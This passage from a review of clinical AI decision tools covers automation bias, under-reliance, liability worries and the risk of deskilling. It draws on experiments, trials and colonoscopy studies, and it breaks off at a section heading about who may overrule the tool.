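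Under-reliance can cancel the benefit entirely. If she has also learned from false alarms to dismiss one in ten of the program's correct marks, she misses another 0.90 × 0.10 = 9%, and the total is back to 15%.

| How the clinician works (per 1,000 abnormalities) | Program missed, and so did she | Program marked, but she dismissed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | – | – | 150 |
| With the program, checking independently | 15 | 0 | 15 |
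| With the program, leaning on it | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Leaning on it, and dismissing one correct mark in ten | 60 | 90 | 150 |

If the program misses a share *m* of findings, the clinician catches a share *c* of those misses, and she dismisses a share *d* of its correct marks, the total missed is *m* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*) × *d*. Suppose she misses 15% working alone and accepts all the program's correct marks (*d* = 0). A program that misses 10% then can't make her do worse, however much she relies on it, but one that misses more than 15% can. If she catches 40% of its misses, she breaks even with a program that misses 25%. Relying on a program is therefore most dangerous when it performs much worse than its users believe, perhaps because the hospital has bought a new scanner or treats patients unlike those in the training data.

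The 1.5% is optimistic even for a careful clinician, because faint abnormalities are hard for both people and software to see. She might catch only 60% of the program's misses even if she didn't rely on it. Researchers therefore can't measure automation bias without knowing how the same people perform without the tool, and many of the experiments don't test this. The calculation also leaves out false marks that she accepts, and it would need a new baseline if the hospital used the program to replace one of two human readers.

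### Experiments with wrong advice

The best-known experiment is from 2023, before most hospitals had language models. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard BI-RADS scale. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the radiologists saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

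| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The percentages compare images with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how the radiologists would have graded the same 12 images unaided. The product was fictional, and its suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, which is more than most hospitals would accept. But a radiologist who sees that many odd suggestions has more reason to become suspicious than one who sees one a week.

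In a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 American hospital clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged the likely causes. Without AI, their accuracy was 73%. Compared with that baseline, it rose by 2.9 percentage points with a standard AI model and fell by 11.3 points with a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to indicate pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

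Later experiments used language models, which give advice in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions.

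Doctors given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given faulty ones. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since only three of the six cases came with faulty suggestions, the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points, assuming the errors didn't affect the other three. The doctors' 20 hours of training wasn't enough to protect them from the errors. Every doctor had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether the group given faulty suggestions would have done better without it.

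In a 2025 simulation by Biro's group at MedStar Health, 20 primary care doctors answered patient messages starting from AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged. Only one doctor corrected all four. The simulation was small, but the task poses a safety problem because usually no colleague reads the reply before the patient does.

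All these researchers had to insert the errors themselves, and at a high rate, because they would otherwise have learned very little from a few dozen volunteers. Error rates are lower where the software makes its own mistakes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) includes a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists read cases with and without an AI model. The model's answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI in 32 observations, and 12 of those met the strict definition of harm from adopting its wrong answer. That is 0.2% of all observations, but one in ten of those in which the AI was wrong. The model's developers reported the trial themselves. The 0.2% helps a hospital estimate how many patients might be harmed, while the one in ten is a better indication of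 how closely the pathologists were checking.

The randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also looked for deference in real consultations, comparing notes that doctors wrote with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and they didn't differ significantly in history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the AI's assessment. The result fits that interpretation, but the notes would also look the same if the doctors had hardly read the chatbot's output.

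### Reasons, citations and warnings

Showing doctors how the software arrived at its advice did not significantly reduce the effect of bad advice in a study by Jabbour's team. The study used image explanations, which highlight the part of a chest X-ray that influenced the model. Some of the biased model's explanations highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, which should have revealed the bias. Doctors' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the explanations, compared with 11.3 points without them. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for AI second opinions, also cites a study in which explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnosis on the screen, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

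Written reasoning may help doctors more than other kinds of explanation. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues (2026), doctors who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning about radiology cases were 12.2% more accurate than doctors without the model, and 7.2% more accurate than those who saw only its answer. But a list of possible diagnoses, the format doctors themselves use, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, according to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*. This may be because doctors can check step-by-step reasoning against the patient's details and spot a step that doesn't fit, whereas a list or a highlighted patch of lung gives them much less to check.

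In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries with CORA, an adviser that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to them so that doctors can check the sources. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could change their own answer. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

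When doctors started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) if none of the citations seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed to have a source may also have been more plausible. The result is still a concern for tools such as OpenEvidence, because the doctors did what careful users should do and read the sources, which in some cases misled them.

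A warning can help if it's specific. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 doctors with AI training who worked through six cases alongside ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate the model was on standard tests, and an accuracy rating for each case with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was an average from three language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

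This is encouraging, but errors the researchers planted are easier for the rating models to catch, because those models have no particular reason to make the same mistakes. A mistake that several models make because they learned from the same literature would get a green light, and the doctor might then check even less.

### Right advice that doctors leave out

In 171 decisions in Chanda's experiment, the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right, and the doctor switched in 110 of them. In another 48, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the doctor held firm in 31. So these doctors lost 61 correct answers by ignoring good advice and 17 by following bad advice. Part of the reason is that CORA was right more often than the doctors, which gave them more chances to ignore good advice. Ignoring a correction also leaves the patient no worse off than without the tool, whereas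 abandoning a right answer does new harm. Still, a hospital that worried only about automation bias would be addressing the less frequent of the two errors.

Language-model advisers have had this problem from the start. *AI Consilium* cites a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with their usual resources, although GPT-4 did well on its own.

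Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested the advice of 20 language models and four clinical AI products on cases drawn from real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Panels of three doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or stopping a drug, by how much they would help or harm the patient. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

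The researchers then ran a randomised study with 101 American generalist doctors. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with a GPT-5.4 chat window and two with any tool they liked. Plans scored modestly higher in both conditions where AI was available, but the assisted doctors still scored below leading language models working alone.

The chat transcripts help explain the gap. They cover 72 of the doctors and 222 cases, with an average of 1.8 messages from the doctor per case. GPT-5.4 often made recommendations that the experts considered appropriate but the doctors left out of their plans. If the doctors had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4, so the doctors and GPT-5.4 each had ideas that the other had missed.

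Not all of this was necessarily under-reliance. Wu and colleagues point out that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a generalist may not think of as part of the answer, and that their scoring software was strict about actions doctors implied but didn't write down. A doctor may also leave out a test because the patient has had enough tests, which is hard to judge from a written case. But the doctors who didn't use the AI scored clearly lower than those who did. Wu and colleagues call this comparison exploratory, since the doctors who chose to use it may differ in skill or have had different cases.

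The best evidence from everyday care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, and it shows how much the rollout matters. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe two versions of Penda's adviser, AI Consult, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*.

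The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when clinicians clicked a button, which they did in about 60% of visits. Penda's reviewers examined 100 of its responses, found none unsafe and gave 64 the top rating. They also found many cases in which the clinician hadn't acted on correct, practical advice.

The second version runs in the background and checks the record each time the clinician finishes an important field. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell is optional to open, and a red pop-up appears for safety problems. The clinician has to read and acknowledge a red alert but can still go ahead without changing anything. Penda had considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take back.

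Early in 2025 Penda gave this version to half its clinicians. Independent doctors then rated the records without knowing who the patients were. The study covers 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics.

| Kind of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
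| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

The effect was weaker at first, although the software was just as good. In the opening weeks, well over a third of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same share as among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then recruited respected colleagues to promote the tool and gave clinicians feedback on their own figures, and the unresolved share fell to about a fifth. Clinicians also triggered red alerts in fewer visits, 35% by the end compared with 45% at the start. They probably learned both to practise better and to write records that don't set off alerts.

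That ambiguity also affects the main result, because the raters judged what clinicians wrote down. A better record can make the same care look better, particularly for history-taking, which had the largest reduction. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not significant. Several of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model the tool uses. Still, the study was large and involved real patients, and the researchers found no case in which the adviser's advice had actively caused harm.

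### When the tool answers before the junior doctor

Nearly all of these experiments tested one person at a screen, but on a ward round several people hear the tool's answer at once. Suppose the consultant, the senior doctor in charge, asks a language-model adviser why a woman with pneumonia is breathing faster, and reads out its answer, fluid on the lungs. An hour ago the junior doctor noticed that one of the patient's calves was swollen, which could mean a blood clot. She would have mentioned it if the consultant had asked her first, but now she would have to disagree with both the software and her boss.

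The error estimate for the scan-reading program can include the junior doctor. Suppose the software and the consultant together miss 6% of important findings, and she would notice half of those. If she always speaks up, the team misses 3%. If she speaks up only one time in three, the team misses 5%, because two thirds of the findings she notices go unmentioned. Nothing about the calf was in the record, so a better model wouldn't have helped.

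That is an inference, since no experiment above counted how often junior staff speak before and after a tool gives its answer. Researchers have measured how junior clinicians respond to AI when working alone, and the results are consistent with this inference. Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions most often. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than others, and people defer more when an answer is hard to check. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with 20 residents (doctors in specialist training), those with more training had about 90% lower odds of automation bias, though with so few people the true effect could be far smaller.

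Junior doctors also use the tools differently from senior doctors. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) watched 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians use a system that displayed a patient's risk over time and the factors behind it. The senior doctors explored the data more, looked for flaws in the system's logic and took slightly longer, while the junior doctors used the display to organise their own analysis. Overall accuracy was about the same as without the system. On a ward round, the person best able to challenge the tool might therefore be the consultant, who has probably spent the least time with the patient.

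Having a colleague to ask may protect doctors from deferring to AI tools. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German interview study, trainee general practitioners said that without a colleague nearby, they found the tools more useful but were also more likely to accept an answer without cross-checking it. Three recalled cases in which they had risked being strongly influenced by the tools. These are impressions, not measurements, but they suggest that the same doctor may check a tool's answers less when alone at night than at a morning meeting.

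The obvious remedy is for people to give their views before anyone opens the tool. For a single doctor, the order may not matter much. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium*, doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources whether it gave the first or second opinion, but in neither case did they reliably beat the AI alone. Unlike a doctor working alone, though, a team can miss observations that a junior member has made but not voiced. So the trial is weak evidence against asking the junior doctor first, which takes about a minute.

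The tool could also have helped her. If it had listed a blood clot among the possibilities, she could have mentioned the calf without contradicting anyone, much as Stanford's alert gave nurses a reason to ring a doctor. The closest evidence from real teams comes from interviews at Duke, where nurses who relayed sepsis alerts said they didn't argue when a doctor disagreed, so rank still decided the matter even when the software supported the junior person. Whether a tool helps junior staff speak up or discourages them probably depends on who is using it and on what colleagues think of a doctor who consults one.

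### Blame pushes both ways

Doctors also have to think about what happens if the patient comes to harm. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes simulated consultations in which British clinicians used six versions of an AI decision aid with actors as patients. The clinicians and the actors agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. Lawton and colleagues warn that doctors could become a "liability sink", absorbing blame for choices that developers and hospitals made earlier.

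Research with mock jurors suggests that fear of being sued could push doctors towards agreeing with the software. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to judge an invented lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the story involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it, 72.9% did. When the AI had missed it too, the figure was 50.0%, not significantly different from the story without AI. A radiologist who knew this would have a legal reason to hesitate before dismissing anything the AI flagged, including false alarms, which could lead to unnecessary scans.

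Kevin Tobia and colleagues found a similar pattern for treatment decisions in a 2021 study of about 2,000 people. Doctors who followed AI advice to give standard care were blamed less than those who rejected it. But doctors who gave standard care after rejecting AI advice to give unusual treatment got no comparable protection. Real trials have judges, expert witnesses and months of argument, so these percentages predict verdicts poorly. They matter mainly because doctors may act on what they expect a jury to think.

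The same fear can keep doctors away from the tools. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, interviewed 19 American doctors, from first-year residents to veterans, and showed them a mock-up of a program that recommends drugs and doses. In their existing software, doctors have to click to confirm that they have read the most serious drug warnings, and the click becomes part of the medical record. They didn't know whether opening an AI recommendation would also be recorded. If it were, a doctor who read the recommendation and rejected it would leave evidence for a future lawsuit. One said "it's my license that's on the line, not the AI's", and some preferred not to open the recommendations.

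Legal worry also had a good effect on care teams. Almost all the doctors said they would still consult a specialist or pharmacist about a difficult case, and record the conversation, even when they agreed with the AI. A documented talk with a colleague shows that they met the professional standard, and they doubted that a program's agreement would. All but one said they would make their own decision and check it against guidelines before looking at the recommendation. But these were answers about a non-working mock-up, given in an interview of about an hour, and the doctors in the experiments with wrong advice were less careful.

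*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of how people respond to medical accidents. Participants held the hospital more responsible, and said they were more likely to complain or take legal action, if AI had played a part than if a human doctor had acted alone. The reaction was milder when the doctor had worked interactively with the AI. The University of Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, where some of the researchers work, concludes that hospitals should keep doctors' oversight visible and meaningful.

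Hospitals will find it easier to show that a doctor has reviewed the tool's recommendation than to make sure the review is meaningful. A checkbox labeled "I have reviewed this recommendation" would probably reassure patients and protect the hospital, but it would also move responsibility to a doctor who may have had thirty seconds to look. The experiments on deference suggest that such a doctor would catch some errors and miss many. What people say they would do after reading about an accident is also a weak guide to how many would sue.

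Fear of liability probably harms colleagues most when it stops doctors from reporting the software's mistakes. Many of the doctors Mansi and colleagues interviewed wanted to correct the program's errors, because another doctor might act on the same bad recommendation. But they weren't sure whether a comment typed into the program would count as medical documentation, or whether noticing one mistake would make them responsible for catching the others. One said they would avoid the feedback button and email the medical director instead, as they would about any other broken equipment. Until the director acts on the email, the next doctor to open the program sees the same recommendation with no warning.

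## Loss of skill and changes in training

Doctors can catch an AI program's mistakes only while they can still do the work themselves, but using the program may take away the practice that maintains their skills. This decline in ability is called deskilling. In a survey of American healthcare workers, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). Deskilling is hard to measure, and most measurements so far come from colonoscopy.

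### The easy cases were the practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why to expect deskilling, writing about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automated whatever they knew how to automate and left the operator to watch the machine and take over when it failed. An operator who only watches gets out of practice, but taking over requires more skill than usual because the process is already behaving abnormally.

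An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an unpractised one overshoots and then can't tell whether the strange readings come from a fault in the process or from his own corrections. His knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. He also lacks an up-to-date sense of the plant's state. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, much as a night nurse does at a handoff. Someone who has to take over an automated process when it fails may have no time for that.

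If a program reports the straightforward chest X-rays by itself and passes a radiologist only the 10 in every 100 that it can't settle, nearly all the X-rays she reads are hard, and she sees few ordinary ones for comparison. After some years, she may be worse at reading the hard ones than she was when she read all 100.

A trainee who joins the department later may never learn the skill, because she doesn't get the 90 ordinary X-rays her seniors learned on. Bainbridge raised the same concern about automated plants, which depended on the skills of former manual operators that later generations couldn't be expected to have.

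The trainee may also learn the tool's errors. If the program regularly misses faint rib fractures and she treats its marks as the right answers, she learns to see those ribs as normal. In Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute's *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), volunteers judged artificial tissue samples for an invented disease, some with advice from a supposed AI that made systematic mistakes. Those who had received the advice went on making the same mistakes after it stopped. The volunteers weren't doctors and the task was simple, so the experiment shows that people can pick up a tool's errors, but not how often clinicians do.

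Medical educators sometimes call failing to acquire a skill "never-skilling" and learning the tool's errors "mis-skilling". Each kind of damage needs different evidence.

| Kind of damage | Who is at risk | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | Experienced clinicians | Their results without the tool, compared with their own earlier results |
| Never acquiring it | Trainees who start after the tool arrives | Their results without the tool, compared with trainees who learned without it |
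| Learning the tool's errors | Mainly trainees | Mistakes that match the tool's more often than chance would explain |

### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Endoscopists with higher rates prevent more cancer, so the rate is a widely accepted measure of their performance. AI tools for colonoscopy draw a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp.

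Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The tool switched itself on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, while the doctors were getting used to the tool.

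Without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds (0.53 to 0.89). All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the relevant worry is loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change, which suggests that the doctors were mostly missing less dangerous growths.

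The most obvious alternative explanation is that the doctors were busier. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Doctors with more patients may examine each one less carefully. This is usually checked by measuring how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, but the researchers had no data on this, as Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

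The patients in the two periods may also have differed. Those in the later period were slightly younger and more often male, though the adjustment should have accounted for that. But the researchers didn't know why 37% of patients had come for a colonoscopy, and people from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. Zhou adds that it isn't clear whether patients were examined without AI purely by chance after the tool was introduced.

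The five women doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. There is no obvious reason why AI would deskill women five times as much as men. The women started from an unusually high rate, as did the two centres where detection fell most, and unusually high rates tend to fall back on their own. The paper mentions this possibility for the centres.

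On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had the tool. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier randomised trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because their comparison groups included doctors who had already become worse at finding adenomas from using the tool. But AI normally raises detection, and here it didn't restore the old rate, so a change in the patients or the workload is at least as good an explanation as a loss of skill.

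A 2022 experiment by Troya and colleagues offers some evidence for a mechanism, as endoscopists' eyes moved less across the image when they had AI help. But Romańczyk has said that his team couldn't tell whether doctors saw less without the tool or carried out the examination differently, according to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*. The team also didn't test whether the drop was reversible. In December 2025 the journal printed letters about the team's study, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). Romańczyk's team replied that their work was hypothesis-generating, which seems right.

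### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

A better-designed study followed in June 2026. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tracked 13 Norwegian endoscopists as they worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) examined a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms.

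| | Poland (Budzyń and colleagues) | Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) | Japan (Okumura and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced | No beginners |
| Examinations | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013 over three phases | 4,712, half with AI |
| Period | About 6 months | 3.5 years | 3 years |
| What counted as a find | Any adenoma | Any polyp of 5 mm or more | Any adenoma |
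| Detection without AI, before and after | 28.4%, then 22.4% | Experienced 28.3%, then 27.2%; inexperienced 31.9%, then 36.3% | No decline |

Among the experienced Norwegian endoscopists, the odds of a detection after the tool was withdrawn were 0.93 times the earlier odds (0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but it includes some of the smaller falls that are also consistent with the Polish data. The two studies also counted different things, so if the Polish doctors were missing mainly tiny adenomas, the Norwegian measure would not have shown the same decline.

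The best evidence on trainees comes from the seven inexperienced doctors. Their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool and was 36.3% afterwards. Once the researchers had allowed for differences between the doctors, the odds of detection afterwards were about the same as at the start (1.03 times the earlier odds, 0.79 to 1.34). So the doctors did better with the tool but kept little or none of the gain. This is reassuring about harm, but it doesn't rule out never-skilling, because the last phase started roughly a year and a half after the first and trainees might be expected to improve in that time anyway. Without a group who never had the tool, nobody can say whether they would have improved more. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

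In Japan, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better even in the rooms without AI, while weaker doctors stayed the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that it came from one hospital and that some of the researchers had developed the tool. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), highlights a more worrying result from the same study, that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI. The letter attributes this to the AI's boxes drawing attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. That could be true, but a cancer is usually harder to overlook than a small polyp, so the two groups of patients may not have been as alike as the matching suggested.

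On balance, these studies don't show that AI makes experienced endoscopists worse. The Polish result is a warning, but it comes from a messy six-month period, and the longer studies found nothing like it. None of the studies included people who learned with the tool from their first day, so they are much weaker evidence about that group.

### Trainees beside the surgical robot

Training can shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. Matthew Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) draws on a two-year comparison of robotic and open surgery at five sites and on interviews covering 13 leading American teaching hospitals. A surgeon at a console controlled the robots' every movement, so they weren't AI.

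In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs another pair of hands. The trainee starts by holding tissue back, then stitches, then does more of the operation each month with the senior beside her. In robotic surgery, one person can control the camera and the instruments, so the trainee is no longer needed for most of the work. If the senior hands over the controls to let her operate, the patient spends longer under anaesthetic. In almost any single operation, it therefore makes sense for the senior to carry on while the trainee watches. Hundreds of these reasonable choices led to fewer surgeons being trained, though nobody intended it.

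Only a minority of the trainees became competent with the robot. Those who did specialised in it early at the expense of their general training, rehearsed away from the operating room, and operated near the limit of their ability with less supervision than the rules required. Beane called this shadow learning. Their seniors neither approved nor punished it. Training with robots may have improved since, so his study is better evidence of how shadow learning happens than of how many surgeons it affects now.

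The same thing could happen wherever trainees practice by doing useful work that a clinical AI tool can do. A junior radiologist who does the first reading of the overnight scans saves her senior time and learns from his corrections. Once a program does the first reading, hers no longer saves time and slows the department down. Something similar happened at Urban, the hospital with the new CT scanner, where the people who already knew more did the work and so got the practice.

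A hospital can make someone responsible for deciding which AI tools trainees use. Banner Health, an American hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026).

### Writing notes and learning to reason

Ambient scribes could also remove the diagnostic practice that junior doctors get from writing notes. If the junior doctor who admits the invented patient with pneumonia writes the note herself, she has to pick out what matters from half an hour of questions and results, then commit to a diagnosis. Writing "pneumonia" directly below "left calf swollen" might make her consider a blood clot. With a scribe, she reads a fluent draft that may already include a diagnosis, perhaps the one her consultant said aloud.

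The proposed mechanism is the generation effect: people remember things better when they produce them than when they read them. In experiments that Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf published in 1978, volunteers remembered words they had completed from a clue and a first letter better than words they had read. AHRQ suggests that clinicians who use scribes may recall patients less well for this reason, but it has no data on this. The effect also concerns memory, and diagnosing a patient takes more than remembering what she said.

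There is almost no evidence on trainees. The Toronto family doctors who had trouble recalling patients after using a scribe were fully qualified, and neither the large scribe trials nor the Irish study of first-year doctors measured learning. The closest experiment, described by Centrum.cz, is a study of 52 software developers by the AI company Anthropic. Those who let AI write their code scored 17 percentage points lower on a test of understanding than those who worked without it, while those who asked the AI to explain things did better. The test was short and in another field, but it suggests that trainees may learn more from questioning a draft than from accepting one.

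Much of what the Irish first-years wrote was the consultant's plan, hours after the round, and copying someone else's decision is poor practice in making one. Bainbridge noted that managers made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Trainees probably learn more if a scribe writes these notes and they spend the time with patients. The case for handwriting is stronger for admission notes, because the trainee has to explain the illness in them.

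The note also shows the consultant how the trainee thinks. If she writes that the patient has pneumonia and doesn't mention the calf, he can ask about it at the next round. A polished draft can hide that gap from both of them. A hospital could have the scribe record the history and examination but leave the assessment blank for trainees. This would keep most of the time saving, though nobody seems to have tested the arrangement.

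### When a skill can safely lapse

Some lost skills don't matter. Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks the big question about deskilling is whether it is important, Rosenbluth reports in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*. Eighteenth-century doctors examined the heart and lungs without a stethoscope. Many doctors today would struggle to do so, but few patients suffer for it.

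In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he used to worry that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they can deal with many of those complications without opening it. If he's right, surgeons began to lose the old skill some time before the need for it shrank enough to make the loss safe.

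Whether the loss of skill is worth accepting therefore depends partly on how often the tool is unavailable. Let *B* be the detection rate before the tool, *A* the rate with it, and *L* the rate of a doctor who has lost skill and works without it. If the tool is down for a share *u* of examinations, the average rate is (1 − *u*) × *A* + *u* × *L*. Patients do better on average than before as long as *u* is less than (*A* − *B*) ÷ (*A* − *L*). With invented rates of 30% before, 38% with the tool and 24% for the deskilled doctor, the limit is 8 ÷ 14, or 57%. No hospital would accept a tool that was down that often, so on these numbers the loss of skill is worth it. However, patients examined while the tool is down get a rate of 24% instead of 30%. On the Polish figures, taken at face value, patients do worse on average even with no downtime, because *A* (25.3%) was lower than *B* (28.4%).

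The benefit also depends on how often the tool is wrong and whether doctors can still notice its errors. The calculation assumes that *A* stays at 38%. If the hospital buys new cameras and the tool performs worse with them, *A* might fall to 26%. Patients would then be worse off than before the hospital had the tool, but the screen would look the same. A doctor who has kept her skill might notice polyps without boxes around them, but one whose own rate has fallen to 24% is less likely to. A stethoscope doesn't get worse when a hospital's patients change, but an algorithm can. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London, makes this distinction in reply to Wachter. He argues that an algorithm needs lasting human oversight because developers train it at a particular moment and its performance can worsen as the world around it changes.

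Even clinicians who have kept their skills may not notice that a tool is weak. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a sepsis model already in use that scored 0.63 when outside researchers tested it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Spotting a failing tool takes skilled staff, but someone also has to compare its results with what happened to patients.

Van de Sande and colleagues prefer to call the process skill reallocation. An endoscopist who leaves some of the spotting to AI can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and judging what she finds. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills staff need when the tool is absent or misleading. They recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. Bainbridge proposed something similar for plant operators, who would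 take manual control for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator where that was impossible.

If the AI tool works, clinicians who practise without it on real patients will miss more adenomas. A pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials, which Zhou cites, found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. At those rates, a hospital that switched the tool off for one examination in ten would miss adenomas in about 8 more patients per 1,000 examinations. Practising on simulators would avoid this, but they are less realistic. At Zhou's hospital, a three-month trial found no significant difference in detection, with rates of 40.1% with the tool and 41.8% without, and the unit stopped using it.

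## Professional roles, standing and surveillance

Colleagues defer to a clinician partly because she can do something they can't. If a program can do it too, they may consult her less, or mainly want her to check what the program produced. At Suburban, the hospital in Barley's study, technologists gained influence over the doctors because they knew the CT scanner better than the doctors did. Clinical AI tools shift influence too, but hospitals also set rules about who may overrule the tools, and the software can record everyone who does.

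### Who may overrule the tool

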